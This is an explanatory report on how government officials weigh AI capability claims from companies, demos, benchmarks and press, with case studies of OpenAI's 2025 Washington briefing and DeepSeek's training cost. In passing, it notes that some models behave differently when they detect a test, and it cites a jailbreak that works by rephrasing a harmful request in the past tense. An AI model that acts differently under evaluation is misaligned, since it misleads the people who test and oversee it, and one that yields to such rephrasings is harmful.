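# How Officials Learn About AI Capabilities from Company Briefings, Sales Pitches and the Press

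## How officials learn what AI can do

Governments now make decisions that depend on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as whether to buy one for the armed forces, whether to restrict its export, how much to spend on protecting computer networks from it and how worried to be about a rival state's progress. The systems that matter most here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Testing such a model well requires specialists, computing power and, for many models, access that only the developer can grant.

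Most officials have none of these. This includes ministers, legislators and their staff, and people in defence, intelligence and foreign policy who have no technical team to call on. They still have to write or rely on threat assessments, which are official judgments of what an adversary or a technology can do and how likely harm is. A few government bodies do test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but a senator's aide or a desk officer in a foreign ministry sees their work, if at all, among many other documents. Much of that other material consists of company claims, meaning statements about a model's abilities or risks by a firm with a commercial stake in it, which may be the developer, a rival or an investor.

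An official who believes an inflated claim about AI may buy a tool that does not work or overreact to a competitor abroad, while one who dismisses a true claim may leave hospitals and power grids open to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly but evidence about risks arrives slowly, so acting early may be useless or harmful, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

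A few terms recur in almost everything officials hear about AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, though a high score can mislead about what a model does in practice. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks are very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Misuse risk is the danger that people use a model to do harm, such as when a criminal has it write code to attack a bank. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and can't be stopped or corrected. Confusing these two risks leads to the wrong remedy, because screening customers doesn't stop a system from disobeying its operators.

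### The channels

In a closed briefing, company staff or lobbyists meet officials in private, usually with slides, and choose the subject. According to *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, AI lobbyists were spending much of their time explaining how the technology works. Craig Albright, who lobbies for The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called this teaching "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said it is effective because lobbyists build trust by offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote on any bill. The visitors tend to leave out tests that went badly and comparisons with competitors' models, and no outsider is there to mention them.

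Some briefings are informal. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts described salon dinners and private meetings as well as formal panels. One said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub.

In a live demonstration, a model performs a task that the presenter has chosen. This is stronger evidence than a slide because the model actually does the task. But an audience that sees one success learns little about how often the model fails, how many attempts came before, how much the task cost or how much people helped. Suppose a model succeeds at only one in five tasks of a certain kind. A presenter who has tried it on twenty will have about four successes to choose from, and may show a visiting minister only one of them.

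When the official is also a customer, the briefing becomes a sales pitch. The seller chooses which uses to describe and has every reason to dwell on those where the product does well. The seller says little about how the product would work with the buyer's own records, networks and working conditions, where nobody has tried it yet. An interest in sales can also bias advice that looks purely technical. In Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, points out that the chipmaker Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a revenue strategy that depends on the rules for selling chips.

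Developers also publish system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its test results, known risks and safeguards. The company decides which tests to run and which results to publish. But outside researchers can read a system card and contradict it, which gives the company a reason to be careful that it doesn't have in a private meeting. Even so, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including data acquisition and pre-release testing, about which the public knows too little. Readers also need to be able to tell a demanding test from an easy one to interpret a system card.

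Testimony gives officials more control. Legislators pick the witnesses and ask the questions, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution. But legislators can miss important information if nobody thinks to ask about it, and expert witnesses who work for a company may favor their employer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with a background in preventing cybercrime. The witnesses offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company.

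Editors and reporters choose what to report, and they often leave out how a result was obtained. They also rely on the same companies. In 7 of the 17 interviews, experts said the industry influences the media through sponsored articles, jointly hosted events and personal ties, though some added that certain outlets are strongly hostile to technology firms. Several articles may also be based on one company announcement, and an official who reads four of them can easily mistake them for four independent sources.

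Officials have recently started using AI itself as a source of information. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In it, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day. When officials ask a chatbot about AI, their answer comes from a product of the companies they want to know about.

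### How dependent officials are

Congress is the best-documented case. The reporter for Transformer describes company-sponsored briefings that "fill the vacuum" where legislators lack technical knowledge. In the same article, Hammond says people in Congress keep telling him that their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The Google and Meta figures cover all their lobbying, so they overstate the effort on AI. Still, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 lobbyists working on AI issues that year. That would rank AI fourth among all lobbying subjects, behind the budget, taxes and health, although the group warns that its method differs from the one behind that ranking.

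A company can spend heavily on lobbying without convincing officials, so stronger evidence that officials depend on companies is how few alternatives they have. Congress once had its own source of advice on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators, the OTA wrote some 750 reports over 23 years at the request of committee chairs. Congress closed the office in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. It then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta spent more than half of that adjusted amount on lobbying in 2025.

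The nearest replacement is a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up in 2019 and has since expanded from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing". Fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, but critics complain that these too often have links to the industry. FAI co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Germany, by contrast, kept its equivalent of the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

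Independent expertise is scarce. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute says in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that under 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how governments consult citizens about AI, the experts policymakers turn to often work for the major suppliers or have ties to them. Universities might provide independent expertise, but they lack the companies' computing power. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press that he struggled to be heard over the lobbyists.

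Surveys of where officials get their information are patchy, and few concern AI. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, cite a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important" but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) recorded a rise of 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 in the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with their access to such expertise. In Britain, a YouGov poll for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23% of members of parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. These surveys don't show whom congressional staff or members of parliament believe about frontier models.

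The interviews by Wei and colleagues come closer. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and standards officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, meetings, dinners, events | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
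| Information management: withholding facts or releasing chosen ones | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewees worried much more about what officials hear than about donations and gifts, which only four of them thought important. Under information management, they described companies that kept quiet about training data or shared cherry-picked examples of responsible use. The counts need some care because the sample was small and not random, it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and people shown a list of suggested answers tend to give those answers. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy, in the sense of bending it to private ends against the public interest.

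In all these channels, developers know more about the models than officials do. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how it did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. Leading companies also keep internal systems that are stronger than anything on sale, so even an official who spends a week with the public product won't see the strongest ones. But a company can also mislead officials in good faith, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

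In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel describes an unavoidable tension for regulators, who need the industry's knowledge to do their job but become easier for the industry to capture when they seek it. The brief recommends building expertise inside government while still listening to companies. This leaves open how much weight officials should give to what companies tell them in the meantime.

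### Weighing an interested source

An official who ignored every source with a stake in the outcome would have little information left. Della Vigna and Gentzkow observe in *Persuasion* that such sources supply a large share of the information behind political and economic decisions. A biased source can still be informative, to the extent that it makes a claim more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

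Suppose an official thinks a claim about a new model has a 30% chance of being true. The company would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, the claim would be true in 30, and the company would make it in 27 of those. It would be false in the other 70, and the company would make it in 42 of those. Only 27 of the 69 announcements would be true, so hearing one should raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

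An independent evaluation is a test designed and run by a body that neither built nor sells the model, and it gives officials much better evidence than the company's claim. If 30 of 100 possible abilities are real, and the tester reports 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, it will make 27 correct reports and 7 mistaken ones. An official who hears from the tester that the model has an ability can then be about 79% confident that it does. The tester is no better than the company at reporting real abilities, and its advantage comes entirely from reporting fewer false ones.

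| Source | Belief before | Belief after a positive report | Belief if no such report comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30% | 39% | 10% |
| Independent tester | 30% | 79% | 5% |

The last column is easy to overlook. When a company that boasts this freely says nothing, it reveals more than it would have by speaking.

Believing the company fully and ignoring it both cost money. Suppose a government loses $100 million whenever it is unprepared for a real capability, and a precaution prevents the whole loss. If the precaution costs $35 million, an official who ignores the company keeps estimating a 30% chance that the capability is real, doesn't think the precaution is worth buying, and loses $3 billion over the 100 cases. An official who raises the estimate to 39% after an announcement buys the precaution all 69 times and loses $100 million in each of the 3 true cases the company didn't announce,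 for a total cost of about $2.7 billion. If the precaution costs $60 million instead, the official at 39% doesn't buy it and loses $3 billion. An official who takes every announcement as fact buys it 69 times, and the total cost is about $4.4 billion. Waiting for the tester's reports and acting only on those would cost about $2.3 billion.

Source discounting means giving a claim less weight because its source gains from being believed. In this example, the right discount lowers belief from 79% to 39%. Repeating the claim should not reverse the discount. An official who counted the company's announcement and three newspaper stories copied from it as four separate pieces of evidence would end up at 68% without having learned anything new. Admissions deserve a smaller discount than boasts. If a company admits to a certain flaw half the time when it exists and only 5% of the time when it does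 not, an admission raises belief in the flaw from 30% to 81%. A company's warning that its own model is dangerous is harder to weigh, because it is both an admission and an advertisement for the model's power.

In practice, nobody gives the official the 60% figure, but economic theory offers some idea of what it depends on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in most models of communication, the sender either can say anything or can hide facts but not lie about them. Talk in a closed briefing resembles the first case, and a live demonstration resembles the second.

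Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when exaggeration carries no penalty, a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal at most the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a model's ability falls on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants to respond at exactly the true level, the company wants a response 0.1 higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the miss. The official could not trust a precise figure, because the company would gain by inflating it. At most, the company can credibly say whether the ability is below 0.3 ("modest") or above it ("strong"), and the official responds at the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. The message can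 be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer, and it carries no information if the company wants a response 0.25 or more above the true level.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has a fixed number of checkable facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misstate them. If the buyer can spot every omission and assumes the worst about it, the salesman does best to disclose everything, because the buyer would take silence to mean something worse than the truth. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown. A minister with an hour for three demonstrations is in roughly this position, but somewhat worse off, because Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist, while the minister rarely knows how many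 tests the company ran. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, later asked whether sellers who must pay for their own testing will do too little of it, which matters here because a company that never ran a test has no bad result to conceal.

Real listeners are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least until they got repeated feedback. Officials seldom get such feedback quickly. Months can pass before anyone outside the company finds out whether a claim about a model was true, and by then the official may have signed the contract or changed jobs.

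## OpenAI's briefing on "PhD-level" agents, January 2025

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI showed officials and policy specialists in Washington its newest product, a program that writes research reports. News coverage had already linked the meeting to "Ph.D.-level super-agents", software that would supposedly do the work of a highly trained professional. "PhD-level" was too generous a description of the program, but less than two years later the phrase would have been fair for one kind of work in physics.

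### Before the meeting

OpenAI announced the event in the foreword to its economic plan, *AI in America* (2025), dated 13 January. The company said it would hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January to preview the state of AI and how it could drive economic growth. In the plan, OpenAI also asked the government for simpler requirements on frontier models, faster adoption of AI by public agencies, and infrastructure to supply more energy and chips. It proposed that companies that worked with national security agencies on testing be protected from state rules on the same risks. It warned that an estimated $175 billion of investment would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States failed to attract it. Officials who expected rapid progress in AI would have more reason to grant these requests.

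On 19 January, Axios' *Coming soon* (2025) reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce a breakthrough leading to "Ph.D.-level super-agents". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses other software along the way, while a chatbot mainly answers questions. In one example, a user asks for new payment software and the agent designs, tests and delivers it. The claim rested on unnamed sources in the US government and leading AI companies. Directly below this claim, the article reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would give officials a closed-door briefing on 30 January.

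Other outlets reported that Altman might show the super-agents at the briefing, which Axios had not said. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025) described a briefing on new technology, "possibly" the super-agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents"* said the presentation would "reportedly feature" them. Neither outlet had its own source for this, so the three articles amounted to a single report.

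The original Axios article also warned that the AI world is "full of hype", that investors gain from inflating small advances and that the models still made things up. It quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who had complained two days earlier about "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Fortune (2025) called the whole report "rather breathless".

Meanwhile, a bigger rumour was spreading online that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches human intelligence. Altman denied it on 20 January. Fortune reported that he wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that he told fans to cut their expectations by "100x". The denial was credible, since OpenAI had more to gain from the excitement. But Altman had been bolder in private. Days before the inauguration,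 he spoke to Donald Trump by phone for 25 minutes, and three people familiar with the call told The Japan Times (2025) that he said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term. This doesn't contradict his denial, which was about the next month rather than the next four years.

### What the audience saw

Altman and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, presented in a rented office near Capitol Hill. A reporter for the technology newsletter DFD (2025) attended, as did Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser. *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025), a hostile article in a partisan magazine, draws on Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) and also lists Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, as a guest.

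The new product was Deep Research, which searches the internet, follows up what it finds and writes a report with citations. In the live demonstration, Weil asked it to help an imaginary Senate aide prepare for a hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. According to a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald, the tool summarised Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions for a senator to ask.

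Einstein was an easy subject because people have written so much about him that almost any search turns up good material. The nomination was also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the five questions were the right ones. A little-known nominee with a common name would have been a harder test, and closer to what Senate aides do.

Weil told the audience that Deep Research could do in five to 30 minutes tasks that take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days". If a day means eight working hours, the longest of those tasks is 480 times the shortest, and a short memo on a famous physicist is much nearer the short end. OpenAI released the tool on Sunday, 2 February, to subscribers paying $200 a month. The promise at the public launch was to save users "several hours" (Washington Times, 2025).

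OpenAI's Deep Research did its job well. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* compared its response to a query with that of Google's product of the same name. Google's report ran to about 2,000 words and left out the detailed trade-offs that OpenAI's discussed at length, though OpenAI's product cost ten times as much. But OpenAI acknowledged, according to Deccan Herald, that its tool could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain its findings were, which are serious faults in a tool for vetting nominees.

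About a week before the meeting, OpenAI had released another agent, Operator, which could shop for groceries online or book a restaurant table. Kyrylenko mistook Operator for the technology being shown, an example of how quickly relying on a second-hand account leads to errors. Neither product could do what the January article described, which was to take a request for payment software and deliver it finished.

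Nobody at the event challenged Altman, "at least not on the spot", according to DFD. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, and guests asked whether OpenAI still needed so much computing power. Altman answered that staying ahead required expensive infrastructure. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, wrote afterwards that he had sat through a "wholly unimpressive preview" of technology that other laboratories seemed to have shown already. Google's product partly supports his criticism, but the Platformer review suggests that he underrated the difference in quality. Neither DFD nor the New York Times quoted a serving official on what the tool could do, so the briefing's effect on officials' beliefs is unclear.

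OpenAI evidently thought such events worked. When it later announced a Washington office where policymakers could try its products, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in Semafor's *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* that the technology was "our best lobbyist". Altman returned to Washington in July 2026 to brief officials on a newer model, according to Semafor.

### Where the phrase came from

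The January article cited no test that would show what "PhD-level" meant. The term most likely came from results on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of science questions. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it scored about 78% on the hardest part of this benchmark, compared with about 70% for people with doctorates. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

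Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions, each with four possible answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how GPQA's creators, Rein and colleagues, established the human scores. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised their mistakes. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent over half an hour on average and could search the web freely.

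GPQA Diamond, the subset that companies usually quote, has 198 questions, all of which both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because this selection favours questions that experts can answer, the experts' 65% on the full set can't serve as the human score for Diamond. A company that compares its model's Diamond score with that 65% makes the model look better than it should.

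The four-option multiple-choice format also raises raw scores. Someone who knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. On that assumption, a score of 78% corresponds to knowing about 71% of the answers, and the 39% that GPT-4 scored when the benchmark came out corresponds to about 19%. Partial knowledge helps too, since a person who can rule out two of the options will guess right half the time, but researchers working on an open problem have no list of options to choose from.

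### From an exam score to a job

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, uses GPQA to show how claims go beyond the evidence for them. It recommends that policymakers identify what a claim is about, state it exactly and then check whether the test supports it. Claims about abstractions such as intelligence or reasoning need much more evidence than claims about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic.

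The brief separates five kinds of validity. The last column of the table applies them to the claim that a high GPQA score shows a system can do a doctoral researcher's job, a stronger claim than any the brief examines.

| Validity | Question to ask | Problem with using GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It leaves out planning, experiments and writing |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with a trusted standard? | They would have to match results on real research projects |
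| Construct | Does the test measure the ability named? | Choosing among four answers is not doing research |
| External | Do results hold in other settings? | It covers three sciences in one format |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | An agency may give the system work it cannot do |

Salaudeen and colleagues mostly accept that a high score shows a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. To conclude that it can answer specialist questions in science generally, an official would need results from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without answer choices. The brief finds little support for the claim that a high score demonstrates general graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA doesn't include enough kinds of reasoning and nobody has shown that success on it carries over to, say, logic puzzles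 or philosophy.

A researcher's job involves more than answering questions like those in GPQA. Doctoral researchers spend months finding a question worth asking, reading earlier work, choosing a method, and discovering that the method doesn't work. GPQA doesn't test the first of these tasks, because it supplies questions that already have answers.

Mistakes can also accumulate over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent will then succeed in only about 36% of projects (0.95 to the 20th power). People with the same error rate can do much better if they notice their mistakes and go back to fix them, but a multiple-choice exam hardly tests that ability.

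GPQA is still useful, because a model that failed it would have been a poor candidate for scientific work. A low score would therefore have counted strongly against OpenAI's claims, but a high score counts only weakly in their favour. Direct evidence of the gap came within a month of the briefing. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave several models 57 new physics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. The research-level problems remained "mostly unsolved", even though the models included o1, which had outscored the PhD holders on Diamond. The researchers tested the smaller o3-mini but not the full o3 model behind Deep Research. They thought AI-assisted research in theoretical physics might become possible in the near future, which turned out to be right.

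### One model, several scores

Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, the score depends on how the testers run it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quoting ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. The adapted score is useful to a buyer who will run the model with that software. An official comparing companies needs the standard score, because a rival's model might also do better with a setup adapted to it.

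Internet access can also affect scores. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 physics problems, once with web search and once without. An earlier Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 with search and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 with search and 26 without, mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems when it had search. Each agent took the test only once per condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

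Graders also make mistakes. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), physicists read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at a set of research projects and found nine that the graders had wrongly failed. Correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. An official who hears a single percentage should ask what tools the model had, how many attempts it got and who checked the answers.

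### How the phrase stands in late 2026

The problems that Chandra and colleagues collected are much closer to a physicist's work than GPQA is. Specialists supplied unpublished calculations with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Often they took a result from a recent paper and changed the conditions. One problem is to calculate a quantity in a model of a four-dimensional black hole, where the published paper used five dimensions. To solve it, a physicist would find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them and handle the points where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

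GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without human hints, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. With only 50 problems and a single run, its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own solutions, so those solutions may have leaked into the models' training data. One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, but the result favours a competitor's model, so this is little reason to discount it.

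Supervisors often give such exercises to students starting a doctorate, so "PhD-level" is a reasonable description of the performance. It may even be too modest, because no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Officials who heard the phrase in 2025, learned how little evidence supported it and stopped listening would now be badly underestimating these systems. The test is already saturated for Astra, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the top models. The same happened to several hacking tests in 2026.

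Chandra and colleagues chose "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. They stress that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has decided what is worth calculating. In their experience, agents dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard.

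You et al. tested agents on something closer to the whole job. Forty-two physicists turned their own past research into 56 projects, which had originally taken about 270 days on average. An agent gets a brief like one a senior scientist might give at the start, with no method specified, and has up to ten hours to read the literature, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the project's author considers essential to the science.

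| Test of GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting | Work required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, with web search | A defined calculation, a day or less for a top expert | 98% |
| FrontierPhysics, numerical results only | The results of a research project | 39.3% |
| FrontierPhysics, full pass | Correct results and a scientifically sound paper | 23.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the full projects but passed only 27.4% of its attempts. When the physicists examined 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, run at a slightly lower effort setting, they seldom found that it lacked knowledge of physics. In 48% of the failures its reasoning was not rigorous enough, and in 34% it lacked the intuition to see what mattered (some attempts had both faults). A typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. The check then passed, which would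 have given a reader who saw only the finished paper more confidence in a wrong answer.

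## DeepSeek's training cost, January 2025

Three days before OpenAI's briefing, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to have matched leading American models for $5.6 million. The figure was probably accurate, but it covered only the final training run of one model, and many people took it for the full cost of developing the model.

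### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. About 96% of this was for pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

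Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek warned that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", in which engineers change one part of a design to see what it contributes. DeepSeek did not mention failed runs. It reported that the official run never returned to an earlier saved version, and any run abandoned before the official one would presumably count as prior research. DeepSeek also listed no cost for salaries or for making the R1-series model whose reasoning it transferred to V3 in the last stage of training.

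Buying the 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure, which is based on renting them. Rent is still a fair way to price a single run, because the owner can use the chips again. But a government that wants to know what a rival had to invest also needs the cost of the chips and the research.

Some people also doubted the figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports it with an estimate of about 2.5 million, a tenth lower. The estimate is based on V3's size, which anyone can check because the model is public, and a rule of thumb for how much text a model of that size needs. DeepSeek could have done other runs that it didn't report, but it had no need to understate the GPU-hours for this one.

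### How the figure spread

On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. A week later DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Economy Middle East, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company. The figure for DeepSeek's training cost had been public for a month by then.

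*Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that V3 and R1 appeared to rival leading models "at a fraction of the price". It added that "by some estimates" DeepSeek had developed R1 for 3% to 5% of the cost of OpenAI's newest reasoning model, but did not say whose estimates. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure did not cover R1, and it excluded research that the cost of developing a model would normally include. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published a week later, was more careful, saying that DeepSeek had "reported training" a model for that amount.

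Bank of America called DeepSeek's cost claim "misleading" because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had said openly that the figure excluded them, so much of the confusion probably came from people who heard the number second-hand.

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry when he spoke to House Republicans in Miami on 27 January. He also thought it could be good news because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less" and hopefully reach the same solution, NDTV reported. His administration "appears to have been blindsided", Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the news supported Trump's earlier revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI. Senate leaders of both parties responded that America needed to lead in AI, according to a newsletter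 from the consultancy FGS Global (2025).

Trump's "billions" and DeepSeek's millions cover different expenses. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips than DeepSeek's, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

| Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip rental for the final run of DeepSeek-V3 |
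| About $62 million | Chip rental for Llama 3.1 405B, at the same $2 an hour |
| $65 billion | Meta's planned capital spending |

DeepSeek's training run cost about one-eleventh as much as Meta's, which is impressive engineering. Anyone who compared its cost with Meta's whole capital budget would have thought the run was more than 10,000 times cheaper.

### Had export controls failed?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in order to slow its progress. On 29 January, two days after the market fell, a think tank and two members of Congress published opposite conclusions about whether the restrictions were working.

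Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who have few chips learn to use them efficiently, while American companies lose sales. Efficient methods are also harder to restrict than chips, because they can spread through published papers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* similarly concludes from DeepSeek's V3 model that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely halt progress in the countries they target.

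John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to reject the claim that export controls had failed. They pointed out that Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside the rules. DeepSeek's success with the chip was therefore evidence of a gap in the rules, and officials could learn little from it about what stricter rules would do. The lawmakers asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20, another Nvidia chip that was still exempt. They also wanted to ban most federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models and to tighten licensing for countries such as Singapore, through which chips might reach China.

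Their other evidence was a statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the chip embargo was a major obstacle. In the same interview, Liang said that money had "never been the problem". A Chinese executive who wants the embargo lifted has little reason to tell Washington that it hurts, so there is only slight reason to doubt the statement. It also appeared in English in November 2024, before the debate about V3 began.

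The footnotes to the lawmakers' letter cite a blog post by the policy researcher Lennart Heim, the Liang interview in the newsletter ChinaTalk, a Wired article, Nvidia's quarterly accounts and DeepSeek's own report. The web addresses for the interview and the report end in a tag indicating that someone clicked through from Heim's blog. Committee staff apparently learned about DeepSeek by starting with his well-informed post and following its links to the original documents. The letter doesn't repeat the $5.6 million figure, but it cites only the blog for its claim that DeepSeek's latest model made extensive use of the H20.

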